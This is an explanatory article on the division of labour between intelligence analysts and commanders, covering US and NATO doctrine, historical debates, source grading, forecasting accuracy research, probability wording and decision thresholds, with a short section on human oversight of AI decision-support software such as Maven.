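# Human oversight in military intelligence and decision support: how analysts and commanders divide the work

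## Why armed forces separate analysis from decision

Military intelligence is the work of collecting and interpreting information about an enemy and the surroundings of an operation so that commanders can decide what to do. Modern armed forces assign this work to a separate staff of analysts, who write the assessments and leave the decisions to the commander. Software now does part of the analysts' job by sorting images, ranking possible targets and drafting reports. How well people oversee that software depends on the long-standing division of responsibility within a headquarters.

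### The people in a headquarters

In a headquarters that commands forces from several services, the intelligence staff (J-2) directs collection, analyses what comes in and tells the commander what it means. The operations staff (J-3) plans and runs operations, including strikes, on the commander's behalf. A legal adviser, usually a military lawyer, tells both staffs and the commander whether the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when and how a force may use its weapons) allow what they propose. Only a named commander, or an officer with written delegation, can decide to attack. This power is called engagement authority.

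National agencies support the headquarters. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (Michael DeVine, 2026) lists 18 US intelligence organisations, nine of them inside the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The National Security Agency intercepts communications, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency interprets imagery and makes maps, the National Reconnaissance Office runs the reconnaissance satellites, and the Defense Intelligence Agency analyses foreign armed forces. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), outside the department, runs human sources and writes assessments that draw on every kind of collection. A commander in the field controls few of these resources. Each major US command has a joint intelligence operations centre that passes requests to the agencies and brings back their answers. The agencies may contradict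 the commander's own analysts, but they do not command the force.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Intelligence* (2013), the manual for US intelligence staffs, sets out what each person may do. A new edition replaced it in May 2022, and DeVine's summary of that edition describes much the same tasks. Intelligence officers describe the enemy, estimate what he will do next, take part in planning from the beginning and nominate targets, but they do not choose the plan. The operations staff can insist on an answer by a deadline but cannot demand a particular answer. The commander decides which questions matter most and is free to disbelieve the answers. General Walter Krueger, who led the Sixth US Army in the Second World War, thought a commander was entitled to his intelligence officer's opinion on the enemy's most likely move and entitled to reject it. But a commander may not dictate that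 opinion, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid anyone to bend intelligence towards a desired result or an operation already chosen. British doctrine, in *JDP 2-00*, also gives the joint commander and the intelligence staff separate roles and responsibilities.

### Reasons for the split

The oldest reason is that people in charge want certain things to be true, which can distort how they read the evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff illustrate this with Colonel Arthur Wagner, who headed the War Department's small intelligence office when the United States went to war with Spain in 1898. President McKinley and his Secretary of War, Russell Alger, wanted to invade Cuba by summer. Wagner assessed the Spanish forces, the terrain and the climate, and warned that yellow fever broke out there in the summer months. He advised waiting for winter, and McKinley reluctantly agreed. Alger told Wagner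 afterwards that he would never be promoted again (notice of his promotion to brigadier general reached him on his deathbed), then persuaded McKinley to invade in summer. The invasion succeeded quickly, but disease caused more than 85 per cent of the casualties, and by August less than a quarter of the force was fit for service.

The manual credits this story only to "various sources", and it reads like a polished teaching story for cadets, so its account of the quarrel may not be reliable. Its logic still holds, because Wagner's independence meant that the president heard the warning before he overrode it. It did not stop the invasion, and under American doctrine it was not supposed to.

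Pressure seldom comes as openly as Alger's. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal's list of the ways politics distorts analysis, which appears in the defence journal War on the Rocks, includes analysts who alter reports on purpose. It also includes analysts who gradually soften their conclusions because superiors have repeatedly reacted badly to unwelcome ones, and officials who pick whichever competing assessment suits them. Separation helps against all of these by giving analysts a different boss, or at least a different professional duty, but it does not correct for analysts' own expectations. In 2004 a US Senate committee concluded that many analysts had relied more on their expectations than on the reporting when they assessed Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

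A second reason is that combining intelligence from many sources takes training and time that a commander running a battle does not have. On 1 January 1945 the German air force attacked Allied aircraft on airfields in Belgium, in an operation codenamed Bodenplatte, and the Allies lost several hundred aircraft. The intelligence staff of the US 12th Army Group found afterwards that they had held the information for a warning in separate files. Intercepted messages gave the codename but not its meaning, while an interrogation report on a former Luftwaffe clerk described a plan of that name for mass low-level attacks. Nobody had connected the two. All-source analysis, which combines intercepts, images, human reports and open material into one judgement, exists to prevent such failures.

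The last reason is to make clear who is to blame for mistakes. If the analyst who identified a building could also order its destruction, nobody outside the analysis would be there to question the identification, and after a mistake each participant could blame another. Armed forces therefore make one person responsible for the use of force, and that person also has legal duties. But in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), three researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, argue that commanders, analysts and technicians must all answer for errors that harm civilians, however much of the process a machine performed.

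### How far apart? Kent, Kendall and Gates

Intelligence officers have argued since the 1940s about how much distance analysts should keep from decision-makers. Robert Gates favored closeness, roughly as he is usually described, but Sherman Kent's position was more complex than the support for distance usually attributed to him.

Sherman Kent was a Yale historian who ran a wartime research division and headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. In *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), he argued that analysts who work for policymakers will slant their findings to fit their bosses' wishes, and that good management cannot cure this. He thought analysts should stand behind the decision-makers "with the book open at the right page" and compare options only on request, without recommending one. *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, by the CIA veteran Jack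 Davis, traces these views partly to Kent's experience after the war, when the government moved his research staff into the State Department, which scattered them among its regional bureaus to work directly for policy officials. Kent resigned in 1946.

Yet Kent also wrote that analysts are useless if they do not know what the decision-maker is thinking, and he conceded that too much distance was a greater danger than too little. As a compromise, he proposed that analysts have their own organisation but work hard to get guidance from the people they serve.

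Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run a CIA analytical branch, found this timid. In a review the same year he complained that Kent treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, with analysts employed to read it out. Kendall wanted analysts to tell leaders which factors the United States could change, and how. He would have accepted a forecast about Charles de Gaulle's return to power only if it named the outside influences that might cause or prevent that return. His objection is a strong one, since a bare prediction gives a commander little to work with, but his approach also brings the analyst much closer to choosing the action.

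Kent had grown stricter by the 1960s. As Davis recounts, he was warning colleagues that analysts who spent time with policy officials would become advocates and serve power instead of truth. CIA analysts quoted Kent's later views in the 1980s when Gates, as head of the agency's analytical directorate, tried to push them closer to their customers.

In *The CIA and American Foreign Policy*, Gates (1987) argued for close contact between analysts and policymakers. He wrote that CIA officers could explain how every government in the world made foreign policy except their own. He thought distance also biased analysts. When Secretary of State Alexander Haig asserted that the Soviet Union was behind international terrorism, analysts set out to prove him wrong, and their early drafts left out well-documented Soviet help to terrorist groups and their sponsors. Gates admitted that officials pressure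 analysts by phrasing questions carefully, withholding information, widening or narrowing the issue and occasionally trying to intimidate them. To counter this pressure, he trusted the integrity of analysts, review by several agencies and, above all, critical readers in Congress, to which the CIA sent some 5,000 reports in 1986. He also claimed Kent as an early ally, which is fair given Kent's 1949 book.

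Four years later, at the Senate hearings on Gates's nomination as director of central intelligence, two former analysts testified that he had blocked reports that contradicted a hard line on the Soviet Union and had promoted weak ones that supported it, among them a paper blaming Moscow for the 1981 attempt to kill the Pope. The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction* found them credible; Gates and his defenders disputed the charge. Harold Ford, a CIA colleague on good terms with Gates, opposed him on the same ground, according to The National Interest's *Harold P. Ford and the Integrity of Intelligence*. The episode doesn't prove that closeness corrupts, but the best-known advocate of contact was accused of the fault that Kent had predicted, on the subject from which he had drawn his own example. Gates got the post, and in March 1992 he told CIA staff in *Guarding Against Politicization* that even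 the perception of tainted analysis should trouble them.

The dispute has never been settled. The CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), an anthology for new officials, still presents it as an ongoing debate between "traditionalist" and "activist" schools. Both schools, however, could accept a rule that Gates quoted from William Webster, the CIA director in 1987: policymakers may ignore an estimate, tear it up or throw it away, but they may not change it.

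### Why the split is weaker in combat

The CIA's analysts do not work for the Secretary of State, but in a wartime headquarters the J-2 works for the commander, who sets the staff's tasks and relies on the result the same day. By Kent's standard, this is the same arrangement he left government over in 1946.

Armed forces let commanders direct intelligence work because time and resources are scarce. A commander has a handful of drones and analysts and many possible uses for them, and somebody must rank those uses against the plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe commanders as more than consumers of intelligence. Commanders define the area that matters to them, set the questions they need answered to decide, and set deadlines for the answers. When speed and completeness conflict, speed should usually take priority, provided the staff say what is missing. Intelligence officers writing in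 War on the Rocks go further, arguing that the best American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan "owned" their intelligence effort. They drew on interviews with senior officers and on their own service, which is better evidence of what successful commanders believe than of what made them successful.

A drawback of separating analysis from decision is that a commander can shape an assessment without editing it, by deciding where the staff look. If nobody asks how many civilians remain in a district, the assessment may undercount them.

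Some protection remains because the Joint Chiefs of Staff make the commander responsible for defending the honesty of the intelligence staff and require the J-2 to present dissenting views from outside the headquarters. Those views come from the national agencies, whose analysts report to other superiors. The American Interest's *It's Complicated* (2013) defends this apparently wasteful overlap on the ground that at least two groups of analysts, reporting to different cabinet secretaries, will examine any important question. It is unclear how much this helps a commander who has twenty minutes to decide.

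### Decision support and three kinds of oversight

An AI decision support system is software that processes large amounts of data and gives people detections, rankings, summaries or options, while a person formally decides. The US military's main example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a programme begun in 2017. According to RUSI, its tools combine data from many sources, identify and track objects, propose courses of action, match weapons to targets, and estimate damage before and after a strike. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. Both could use the same image-recognition model, but in a decision support system the model's result goes to a person, who can reject it. This difference shrinks if the person approves whatever appears on the screen.

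People often say that a human "oversees" a military intelligence system, or is "in the loop", without saying what the human does. Suppose the software marks a warehouse as a weapons store. An analyst can check whether the label is true by looking at the image and its date, searching for other sources and asking whether the building has changed hands. The commander decides whether to attack this building now, with this weapon, at this risk to the people nearby, and normally works from a summary that takes the label as given. If the label was wrong, investigators can later establish what the building was and why it was mislabelled. They can punish, compensate and correct the database, but they cannot undo the strike.

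Analysis, decision and investigation can each go well while another fails. A conscientious commander can approve an attack on a wrongly labelled building, and a correct label does not make an attack lawful or wise. Even an excellent investigation cannot replace a check that nobody made. The most common mistake is to cite the commander's signature as proof that somebody examined the data.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends measures that match the three quite closely. It wants operators to train on the software's limits, with qualifying exams for those involved in lethal operations, and commanders to set when, where and in what context their units may use the software. Setting those conditions does not amount to approving any strike the software helps prepare. CSET also wants each unit to have an officer who records the software's faults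 and users' mistakes, because a later review has little to work from without these records.

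## From a commander's question to an assessment

An analyst who checks whether a warehouse is a weapons store is working near the end of a process that began with a commander's question. An invented case illustrates the earlier stages. A force holds the west bank of a river, and an enemy brigade has camped on the east bank. The commander has one reserve battalion, which needs two days to reach the most likely crossing point, and asks whether the brigade will attack within 72 hours.

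*JP 2-0*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2013 intelligence manual, uses almost the same question as a teaching example. It sorts the staff's work into six activities: planning the effort, collecting raw material, turning it into usable reports, analysing those reports, getting the results to the people who need them, and checking how well the work was done. The 2022 edition keeps all six, according to the Congressional Research Service. British officers read *JDP 2-00* alongside NATO doctrine, which has a shorter cycle of direction, collection, processing and dissemination. The US and NATO schemes differ mainly in how they group the same tasks. The public NATO text is *AJP-2(A)* of 2016, because its successor, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security* (2020), is restricted.

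Staffs rarely work through the stages in order. A request for a photograph needs no new flight if somebody already has a recent picture, and an urgent report can reach the commander before any all-source analyst has assessed it. The Joint Chiefs want significant raw reports to go to the commander and the analysts at the same time. The commander at the river may therefore hear on Monday morning that somebody saw bridging vehicles on the road, and form an opinion before the analysts do.

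### Choosing the question

Any section of the staff can propose a question. The intelligence directorate (J-2) collects and ranks the proposals and recommends a list, from which the commander chooses the priority intelligence requirements. These are the questions about the enemy or the surroundings that the commander must have answered to make decisions. Sensors and analysts work on these first, and other valid questions wait until there is time. The Joint Chiefs therefore advise commanders to keep the list short, rank it and rewrite it as the operation changes.

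The 72 hours in the example come from the battalion's two-day march plus a day's margin. If the commander moved the reserve closer, the useful question would change.

Careful analysis cannot make up for a wrong question. Suppose a commander asks whether an enemy brigade will attack across the river within 72 hours, but the brigade plans to leave at night and join an offensive 60 kilometres to the south. The staff correctly answer that it will not attack across the river, and the commander is still taken by surprise. Asking where the brigade could be fighting in three days would have covered both possibilities.

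Laura Coco-Hampton, who runs an intelligence planning division at the Joint Staff, and Karalee Picard, an exercise planner at US Strategic Command, think the link between questions and decisions has weakened. In *Intelligence Reform at 20* (2025), they describe the major US commands as moving from priority intelligence requirements to "key intelligence questions", which analysts write themselves. As a result, they argue, the warning signs that analysts watch no longer match the decisions that operators face. They rely on intelligence planners' observations and give no count of requirements, and planners have a professional interest in planning. But the risk is plausible, because collecting intelligence on a question uses drone hours even if no decision depends on the answer.

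### Turning the question into visible signs

No sensor can detect an intention, so the intelligence staff break the question into smaller ones, which the Joint Chiefs call essential elements of information. These might include where the armoured division is, whether the corps artillery has moved forward, and whether ground crews are loading aircraft with weapons for attacking ground targets. The staff use these questions to work out indicators, meaning observable signs, and then requests specific enough for a drone crew or an agent handler to act on. A few of the indicators for the brigade at the river might look like this.

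| Indicator | Who might see it | Innocent or misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging vehicles within 10 km of the bank | Drone, radar satellite | An exercise, or repairs to a civilian bridge |
| Artillery moves forward | Drone, signals that locate its radars | Preparation to defend the bank |
| A field hospital opens | Human source | An outbreak of illness in the camp |
| Radio traffic suddenly drops | Intercept unit | Broken equipment, or a deliberate bluff |

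Analysts and collection managers write this list, and the commander may never see it. Something is lost in writing it, because it replaces a question about the enemy commander's plans with several about lorries, guns and radios. Every sign in the table fits more than one explanation, and an enemy who guesses the list can stage the signs. The Joint Chiefs also tell analysts to look for missing activity, such as seasonal training that does not happen or an important person absent from a ceremony.

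The staff search their own databases first. If the answer is there, they write it up, and if not, they request new collection, such as a drone flight. This saves scarce flying hours, but it can also bring an old record into a new assessment. For example, if a four-month-old entry places the brigade's bridging company in a barracks 100 kilometres to the rear, a hurried analyst may close the question without sending anybody to look. Accounts of the February 2026 strike on a school at Minab also mention a record that nobody had updated.

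### Sharing out the sensors

Collection managers turn the open questions into tasks by deciding what to look for, in what order, with which sensor and when. The J-2 ranks the things worth looking at, and the J-3 runs the airspace and the aircraft. The two staffs together recommend who gets which drone. A joint board may review the plan for the commander to approve. The national agencies may refuse a request for satellite time.

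Managers get more from the few sensors they have by using one to direct another, for example by using the bearing of an intercepted radio to point a camera. A drawback is that cameras are pointed where the enemy is already transmitting, so a brigade that keeps radio silence attracts less attention.

The usual error at this stage is to treat a gap in coverage as evidence that nothing was there. Suppose the drone watches the crossing point from two until six in the afternoon, and cloud hides the site from optical satellites for two nights. The drone crew report that they observed no bridging vehicles. Somebody shortens this for a summary, and the commander reads that there are no bridging vehicles at the crossing point. Under US standards, analysts should identify critical gaps in the information and work with collectors to close them. They can do so only if the report reaches them with a record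 of when and where the sensor was pointed.

### Processing and grading the reports

Image interpreters, linguists, codebreakers and software turn what sensors collect into something an analyst can use. In one example from *JP 2-0*, a processor compares the frequency, pulse rate and bandwidth of an intercepted radar signal with those of known radars, and the analyst receives only the radar's name. In 2013, the Joint Chiefs already described signals processing as increasingly automated.

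Receiving only the radar's name saves the analyst a great deal of time but hides how good the match was. If the signal fitted one radar only slightly better than another, the analyst won't know unless that doubt is reported with the name. The person who chose between them is often a junior specialist at a distant site, and people at headquarters may not know that there was a choice.

Staffs also grade reports, in the step NATO calls evaluation. The common NATO code has a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A, for a completely reliable source, to E, for an unreliable one. The numbers run from 1, for information that other sources confirm, to 5, for improbable information. F and 6 mean that the grader cannot judge, so a report marked F6 is not necessarily bad. The two grades are separate because an honest agent can pass on a false rumour and a known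 liar sometimes tells the truth.

Suppose a villager with no record as a source says that bridging vehicles are parked in a wood near the river. The grader marks the report F3, meaning that the source is untested and the report is possibly true. The next day an allied service reports the same vehicles in the same wood. The first report now seems confirmed, so the grader raises its credibility rating, but the ally heard it from the same villager.

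The effect of counting one source twice can be worked out with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Assume the brigade has moved up to the river ten times in two years and attacked once, so that the starting chance of an attack is 10 per cent. Assume also that a report like the villager's arrives before 80 per cent of attacks, and on 30 per cent of the occasions when no attack follows. The chance of an attack given one report is

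(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.08 ÷ 0.35, or about 23 per cent.

Treating the ally's report as a second, independent one means squaring the 0.8 and the 0.3, which raises the probability to about 44 per cent. The commander may move the reserve because of this increase, even though the ally's report added no new information.

Good records are the main protection. *Show Your Work* describes a companion directive on sourcing that requires US analysts to attach a numbered endnote wherever a judgement depends on a particular source. A reader can then trace two endnotes back and find that both lead to the same villager, but only if the allied service says where its report came from, which services often refuse to do.

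Checking the analysts who grade reports is harder, because someone has to know the correct scores. *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems* describes a test that uses a scenario whose correct scores the researchers worked out beforehand. The test counts a report as missed if it deserves a 4 or 5 and the analyst gives it 3 or less. It also counts how many of the reports they receive analysts score at all, which is useful for a staff with thousands of reports.

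### What analysts owe the commander under Directive 203

The graded reports then go to the all-source analysts, who in American staffs follow a process called joint intelligence preparation of the operational environment. The analysts define the area that matters, describe how its terrain, weather and people affect both sides, assess the enemy's forces, and set out what the enemy could do, marking the most likely and most dangerous courses of action. At the river, the most likely course might be that the brigade stays put, and the most dangerous might be that it crosses at night.

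Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the rules for the quality of this judgement. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, issued the directive, and the Joint Chiefs want all-source work in military headquarters to meet its standards too. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also follow nine rules of craft, several of which apply directly to the errors at the river.

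Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including the age of the information, which should expose the four-month-old barracks entry. They must separate reported facts from their own assumptions and judgements. If the whole assessment rests on the assumption that the brigade cannot cross without its bridging company, they must say so and explain what follows if the assumption is false. They must examine plausible alternatives, especially unlikely ones with grave results, and name the signs that would change their minds. They must also tell the reader when a judgement differs from the last one published. ODNI forbids them to avoid hard judgements for fear of being wrong. The directive has separate rules on how to word probability and confidence.

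ODNI allows agencies to adapt the standards to the time available and the purpose, so a two-hour assessment in a field headquarters need not look like a national estimate. Each agency enforces the standards by reviewing samples of its own reports and training its analysts every year. An ODNI ombudsman hears complaints of bias or political pressure after an analyst has tried the agency's own channels.

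It is unclear how well the reviews work. The journal editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* summarises an experiment in which Marcoci and colleagues asked raters to apply the standards to intelligence reports. Single raters were unreliable, and it took at least three together to give a dependable verdict. A field headquarters is unlikely to have three qualified reviewers free in the middle of the night.

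Coco-Hampton and Picard accept that the directive has improved how analysts present their work, but they argue that training in it has crowded out military doctrine, and that most analysts who support the commands have no formal training in the four-part routine just described. They compare this to a baseball coach who drills a team in weightlifting and nutrition but never has them practise hitting. The comparison is unfair to the directive in one respect, because an analyst who knows enough doctrine to map a river crossing can still make the mistake of counting the same villager twice.

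The independence rule depends on the people who run the office. In May 2025, days after the release of a disputed assessment, Director Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the acting head and his deputy at the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies. A member of her staff accused the two of politicising intelligence, while Just Security argued that Gabbard's own conduct politicised it. In the summer of 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a further cut of about 30 per cent in ODNI's staff, according to *Estimating the estimators*, though the New York Times doubted how much of the cut had been carried out.

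### How often the forecasts come true

After delivering an assessment, the staff are supposed to evaluate it. The Joint Chiefs suggest counting the sorties flown, images taken and reports written, and judging effectiveness largely by whether users are satisfied. But a commander can be satisfied with a wrong assessment or dissatisfied with a correct but unwelcome one. Measuring accuracy requires recording forecasts and checking them against events, and before 2014 nobody had made a concerted effort to do this with a large set of intelligence forecasts.

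In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports. David Mandel worked for Canada's defence research agency, and Alan Barnes had worked in the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which briefs the Canadian government. The forecasts came from two of the Secretariat's teams, which covered the Middle East and Africa, according to Yirka (2014) in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. In one example Mandel gave in Policy Options, analysts judged it very unlikely, scored as 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war in the next six months.

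The researchers measured calibration and discrimination. Calibration is good when events that analysts call 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. Discrimination is good when analysts give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that do not. Given the brigade's record, an analyst at the river who answered "10 per cent" every time it came forward would be perfectly calibrated but would give no useful warning. The Canadian forecasts did very well on both measures. Discrimination was better among senior analysts than junior ones, and better on easier questions.

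In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts and scored the 2,013 with words such as "likely" that they could convert into numbers. They did not score the other 44 per cent. They again found very good calibration and discrimination, but also underconfidence, meaning that the analysts' probabilities were more cautious than their record justified. Easy topics did not explain the result, and forecasts presented as key judgements were as good as the rest.

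These are the best figures available for working analysts, and they are a reason to doubt the claim that intelligence forecasts are guesswork. They are less useful for judging the brigade's forecasts, because the Canadian analysts were writing strategic assessments, some of them looking months ahead, and no battalion was waiting for their answers. Barnes was also scoring his former organisation, although his method of comparing stated probabilities with events leaves limited room for favouritism.

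American researchers have studied forecasting through contests. Between 2011 and 2015 the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, paid five university groups to forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains how IARPA picked the winner. For each possible outcome, the judges subtracted what happened (1 or 0) from the stated probability, squared the difference and added up the results. Lower scores were better. A forecast of an 80 per cent chance of attack scores 0.08 if the attack happens and 1.28 if it does not, while a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.5 either way. One group, the Good Judgment Project, used volunteers from around the world and found several ways to improve their forecasts.

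*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed a forecasting tournament in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years. The participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so results from such contests may not carry over to an ordinary staff section.

It has been harder to tell whether such methods beat ordinary intelligence reports. In 2018, Stastny and Lehner compared published reports with the agencies' internal prediction market, where employees trade on future events. Readers had to estimate the probability each report implied. In a reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, critics noted that these estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions. The readers' personal forecasts, made after reading the reports, were marginally more accurate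 than the market's. The critics did not prove that the reports were better, but they showed that nobody can score a forecast whose author never stated how likely the event was.

### Testing a technique for avoiding bias

Analysts tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, so agencies teach methods meant to correct the habit. One method, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), appears in the US government's 2009 *Tradecraft Primer* and features prominently in a 2013 handbook from the British Ministry of Defence. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. For the brigade, the explanations might be an attack, an exercise and a bluff. The grid would show that the bridging vehicles fit all three, so they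 don't help the analyst choose between them.

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) helps. They trained some analysts from one cohort in ACH and had them use it to judge probabilities, while the others did the same task with no training and no prescribed method. The trained group was marginally less accurate. Its probabilities were also less consistent with basic rules, such as the rule that the chances of all the possible explanations must add up to 100 per cent.

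Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined what information the 50 analysts in the same experiment had relied on. The analysts randomly assigned to use ACH were less likely to take account of base rates, or how often each explanation is true in general. In the river example, the base rate is one attack in ten approaches. An analyst who ignores it and starts from even odds will read the villager's single report as a 73 per cent chance of attack, when the correct figure is 23 per cent.

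The experiment is evidence that ACH did not bring the gain its teachers promise, but a marginal difference among only fifty analysts does not show that it does harm. The task was also artificial. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, pointed out that earlier tests had used numerical evidence that everyone assumed to be perfectly accurate. An analyst assessing a river crossing never has such evidence. They designed a task in which the reliability of the source and the credibility of the information varied, much as they do in the NATO grades.

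Whitesmith reported in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which analysts saw the evidence. Critics add that marking a grid item by item discourages analysts from noticing that two items depend on each other, so the villager and the ally would occupy two rows and count twice. There is also some doubt about how prone analysts are to confirmation bias. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) ran one study on whether the layout of the grid reduces the bias and another on whether analysts are as prone to it as their reputation suggests.

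Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, blame the way agencies adopt such methods. Prominent insiders with good psychological instincts recommended them, and the agencies taught them without testing whether they worked. Mandel and Tetlock suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that some accepted practices may be making analysis worse.

IARPA has since looked for replacements in software. Its CREATE programme funded four academic teams to build tools that help groups reason together. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes one of these tools, in which users draw a Bayesian network, a map of which facts make others more or less likely. To complete a network for the brigade, analysts would have to enter how often the brigade has attacked before. They could also draw the villager's report and the ally's as two lines from a single sighting.

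## How assessments and doubts reach the decision-maker

The analysts at the river who count the villager's sighting only once estimate the chance of an attack at about 23 per cent. The commander needs that figure, and also needs to know that it rests on only one untested source and ten earlier approaches. American analysts report likelihood, the chance that a judgement is true, separately from confidence, the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it.

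Likelihood can stay the same while confidence changes. If the force had collected 200 such reports over many years and attacks had followed 46 of them, the estimate would still be 23 per cent, but the analysts could give it with high confidence.

### Putting odds into words

Analysts usually write "unlikely" or "probable" without giving a number. In March 1951 the American agencies warned in a joint estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

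Kent then put the question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed the wording. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, he wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), so even the people who approved the sentence did not agree on its meaning.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that gave odds for five phrases. "Probable" meant 75 per cent, give or take 12, and "almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take 6. They wanted to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to write "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought the table gave language a false precision, and he gave up hope of printing it in every estimate.

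A survey from the same period was more encouraging. The most common value for "probably" was 75 per cent among analysts and 70 among policy officials, and for "almost certainly" it was 90 in both groups. But analysts most often took "may" to mean an even chance, while Kent listed it as a synonym for "possible", with no odds attached.

In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried printing probabilities as percentages in two of its main publications. The current directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) expresses probability in words and ties them to percentage ranges. It requires analysts to use one of two sets of terms and strongly discourages mixing the sets.

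| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An estimate of 85 per cent is "very likely" today but was "probable" in Kent's table, so a reader comparing old reports with new ones needs to know which scale the writer used. The bands are also wide. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, and Richard Zeckhauser, an economist, object that a word such as "remote" could stand for one chance in ten or one in a million, a difference that matters to a planner worried about a nuclear launch.

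Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, also argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single number. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two jars. In one jar 40 per cent of the marbles are red and in the other 80 per cent, but you don't know which is which. Your chance of winning is 60 per cent, the average of the two. By the same reasoning, a commander who reads "likely" and knows nothing more should treat it as 67.5 per cent, the middle of the band. An analyst who believes the probability is 78 per cent leaves out useful information by writing only "likely".

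The usual objection to numerical estimates is that they look more scientific than the evidence justifies. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that decision-makers may misread numbers, but point out that people also misread ranges and that analysts can state their doubts separately.

### Reporting confidence

Confidence levels are supposed to keep an analyst's doubt separate from the judgement itself. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers blend them. A tired commander who reads "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could remember only "high" and "attack". The staff at the river should write that an attack is unlikely, then say in a new sentence that they have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one untested source.

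Even senior officials confuse likelihood with confidence. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, described the estimates of whether Osama bin Laden was in Abbottabad as "percentages of confidence". Four years later he signed the directive instructing analysts to keep the two separate.

ODNI's directive lists what confidence may rest on, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analysts' grasp of the subject, but it does not define low, medium or high confidence. The National Intelligence University (2024), the agencies' own college, blamed this omission for the difficulty of applying the rule and asked whether analysts should use confidence levels at all. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) observed in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to explain what "confidence" means.

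One proposal is for analysts to report an estimate's responsiveness, meaning how far it could move if the staff had more time. This is more useful to a commander than "medium confidence" because it helps in choosing between acting now and waiting.

### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose a commander can either act on a judgement or do nothing. Acting brings a gain of B if the judgement is true and a loss of C if it is false. If p is the probability that it is true, the average result of acting is

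pB − (1 − p)C.

Acting is better than doing nothing when this is more than zero, which means that pB must be greater than (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and so

p > C ÷ (B + C).

If a mistake would do three times as much harm as a success would do good, the commander should act only when the probability of success is above 75 per cent. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. The good includes any harm that the action prevents.

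In the river example, suppose that leaving the crossing undefended against a real attack would be twice as bad as sending the reserve battalion on a wasted march. The commander should then send the battalion if the probability of an attack is above one in three. With the correct estimate of 23 per cent, the battalion stays where it is. With the 44 per cent that comes from counting the villager's report twice, it marches. The commander has judged the stakes correctly in both cases, so the analysts' mistake alone changes the decision.

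Analysts supply the probability (p), because it depends on evidence about the enemy. The commander supplies the benefit (B) and the harm (C), because they depend on the purpose of the operation and on losses for which he must answer. Analysts and commanders sometimes take on each other's part.

Analysts intrude on the commander's decision when they shade an estimate to be careful. Suppose they think there is an 80 per cent chance that a building is a headquarters, but report 70 per cent because they fear the consequences of a mistake. The commander has already allowed for those consequences in setting a threshold of 75 per cent, so they are counted twice and he cancels a strike that his own standards would have allowed. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that this kind of caution leads people to give lower odds to something they hope for and higher odds to something they dread.

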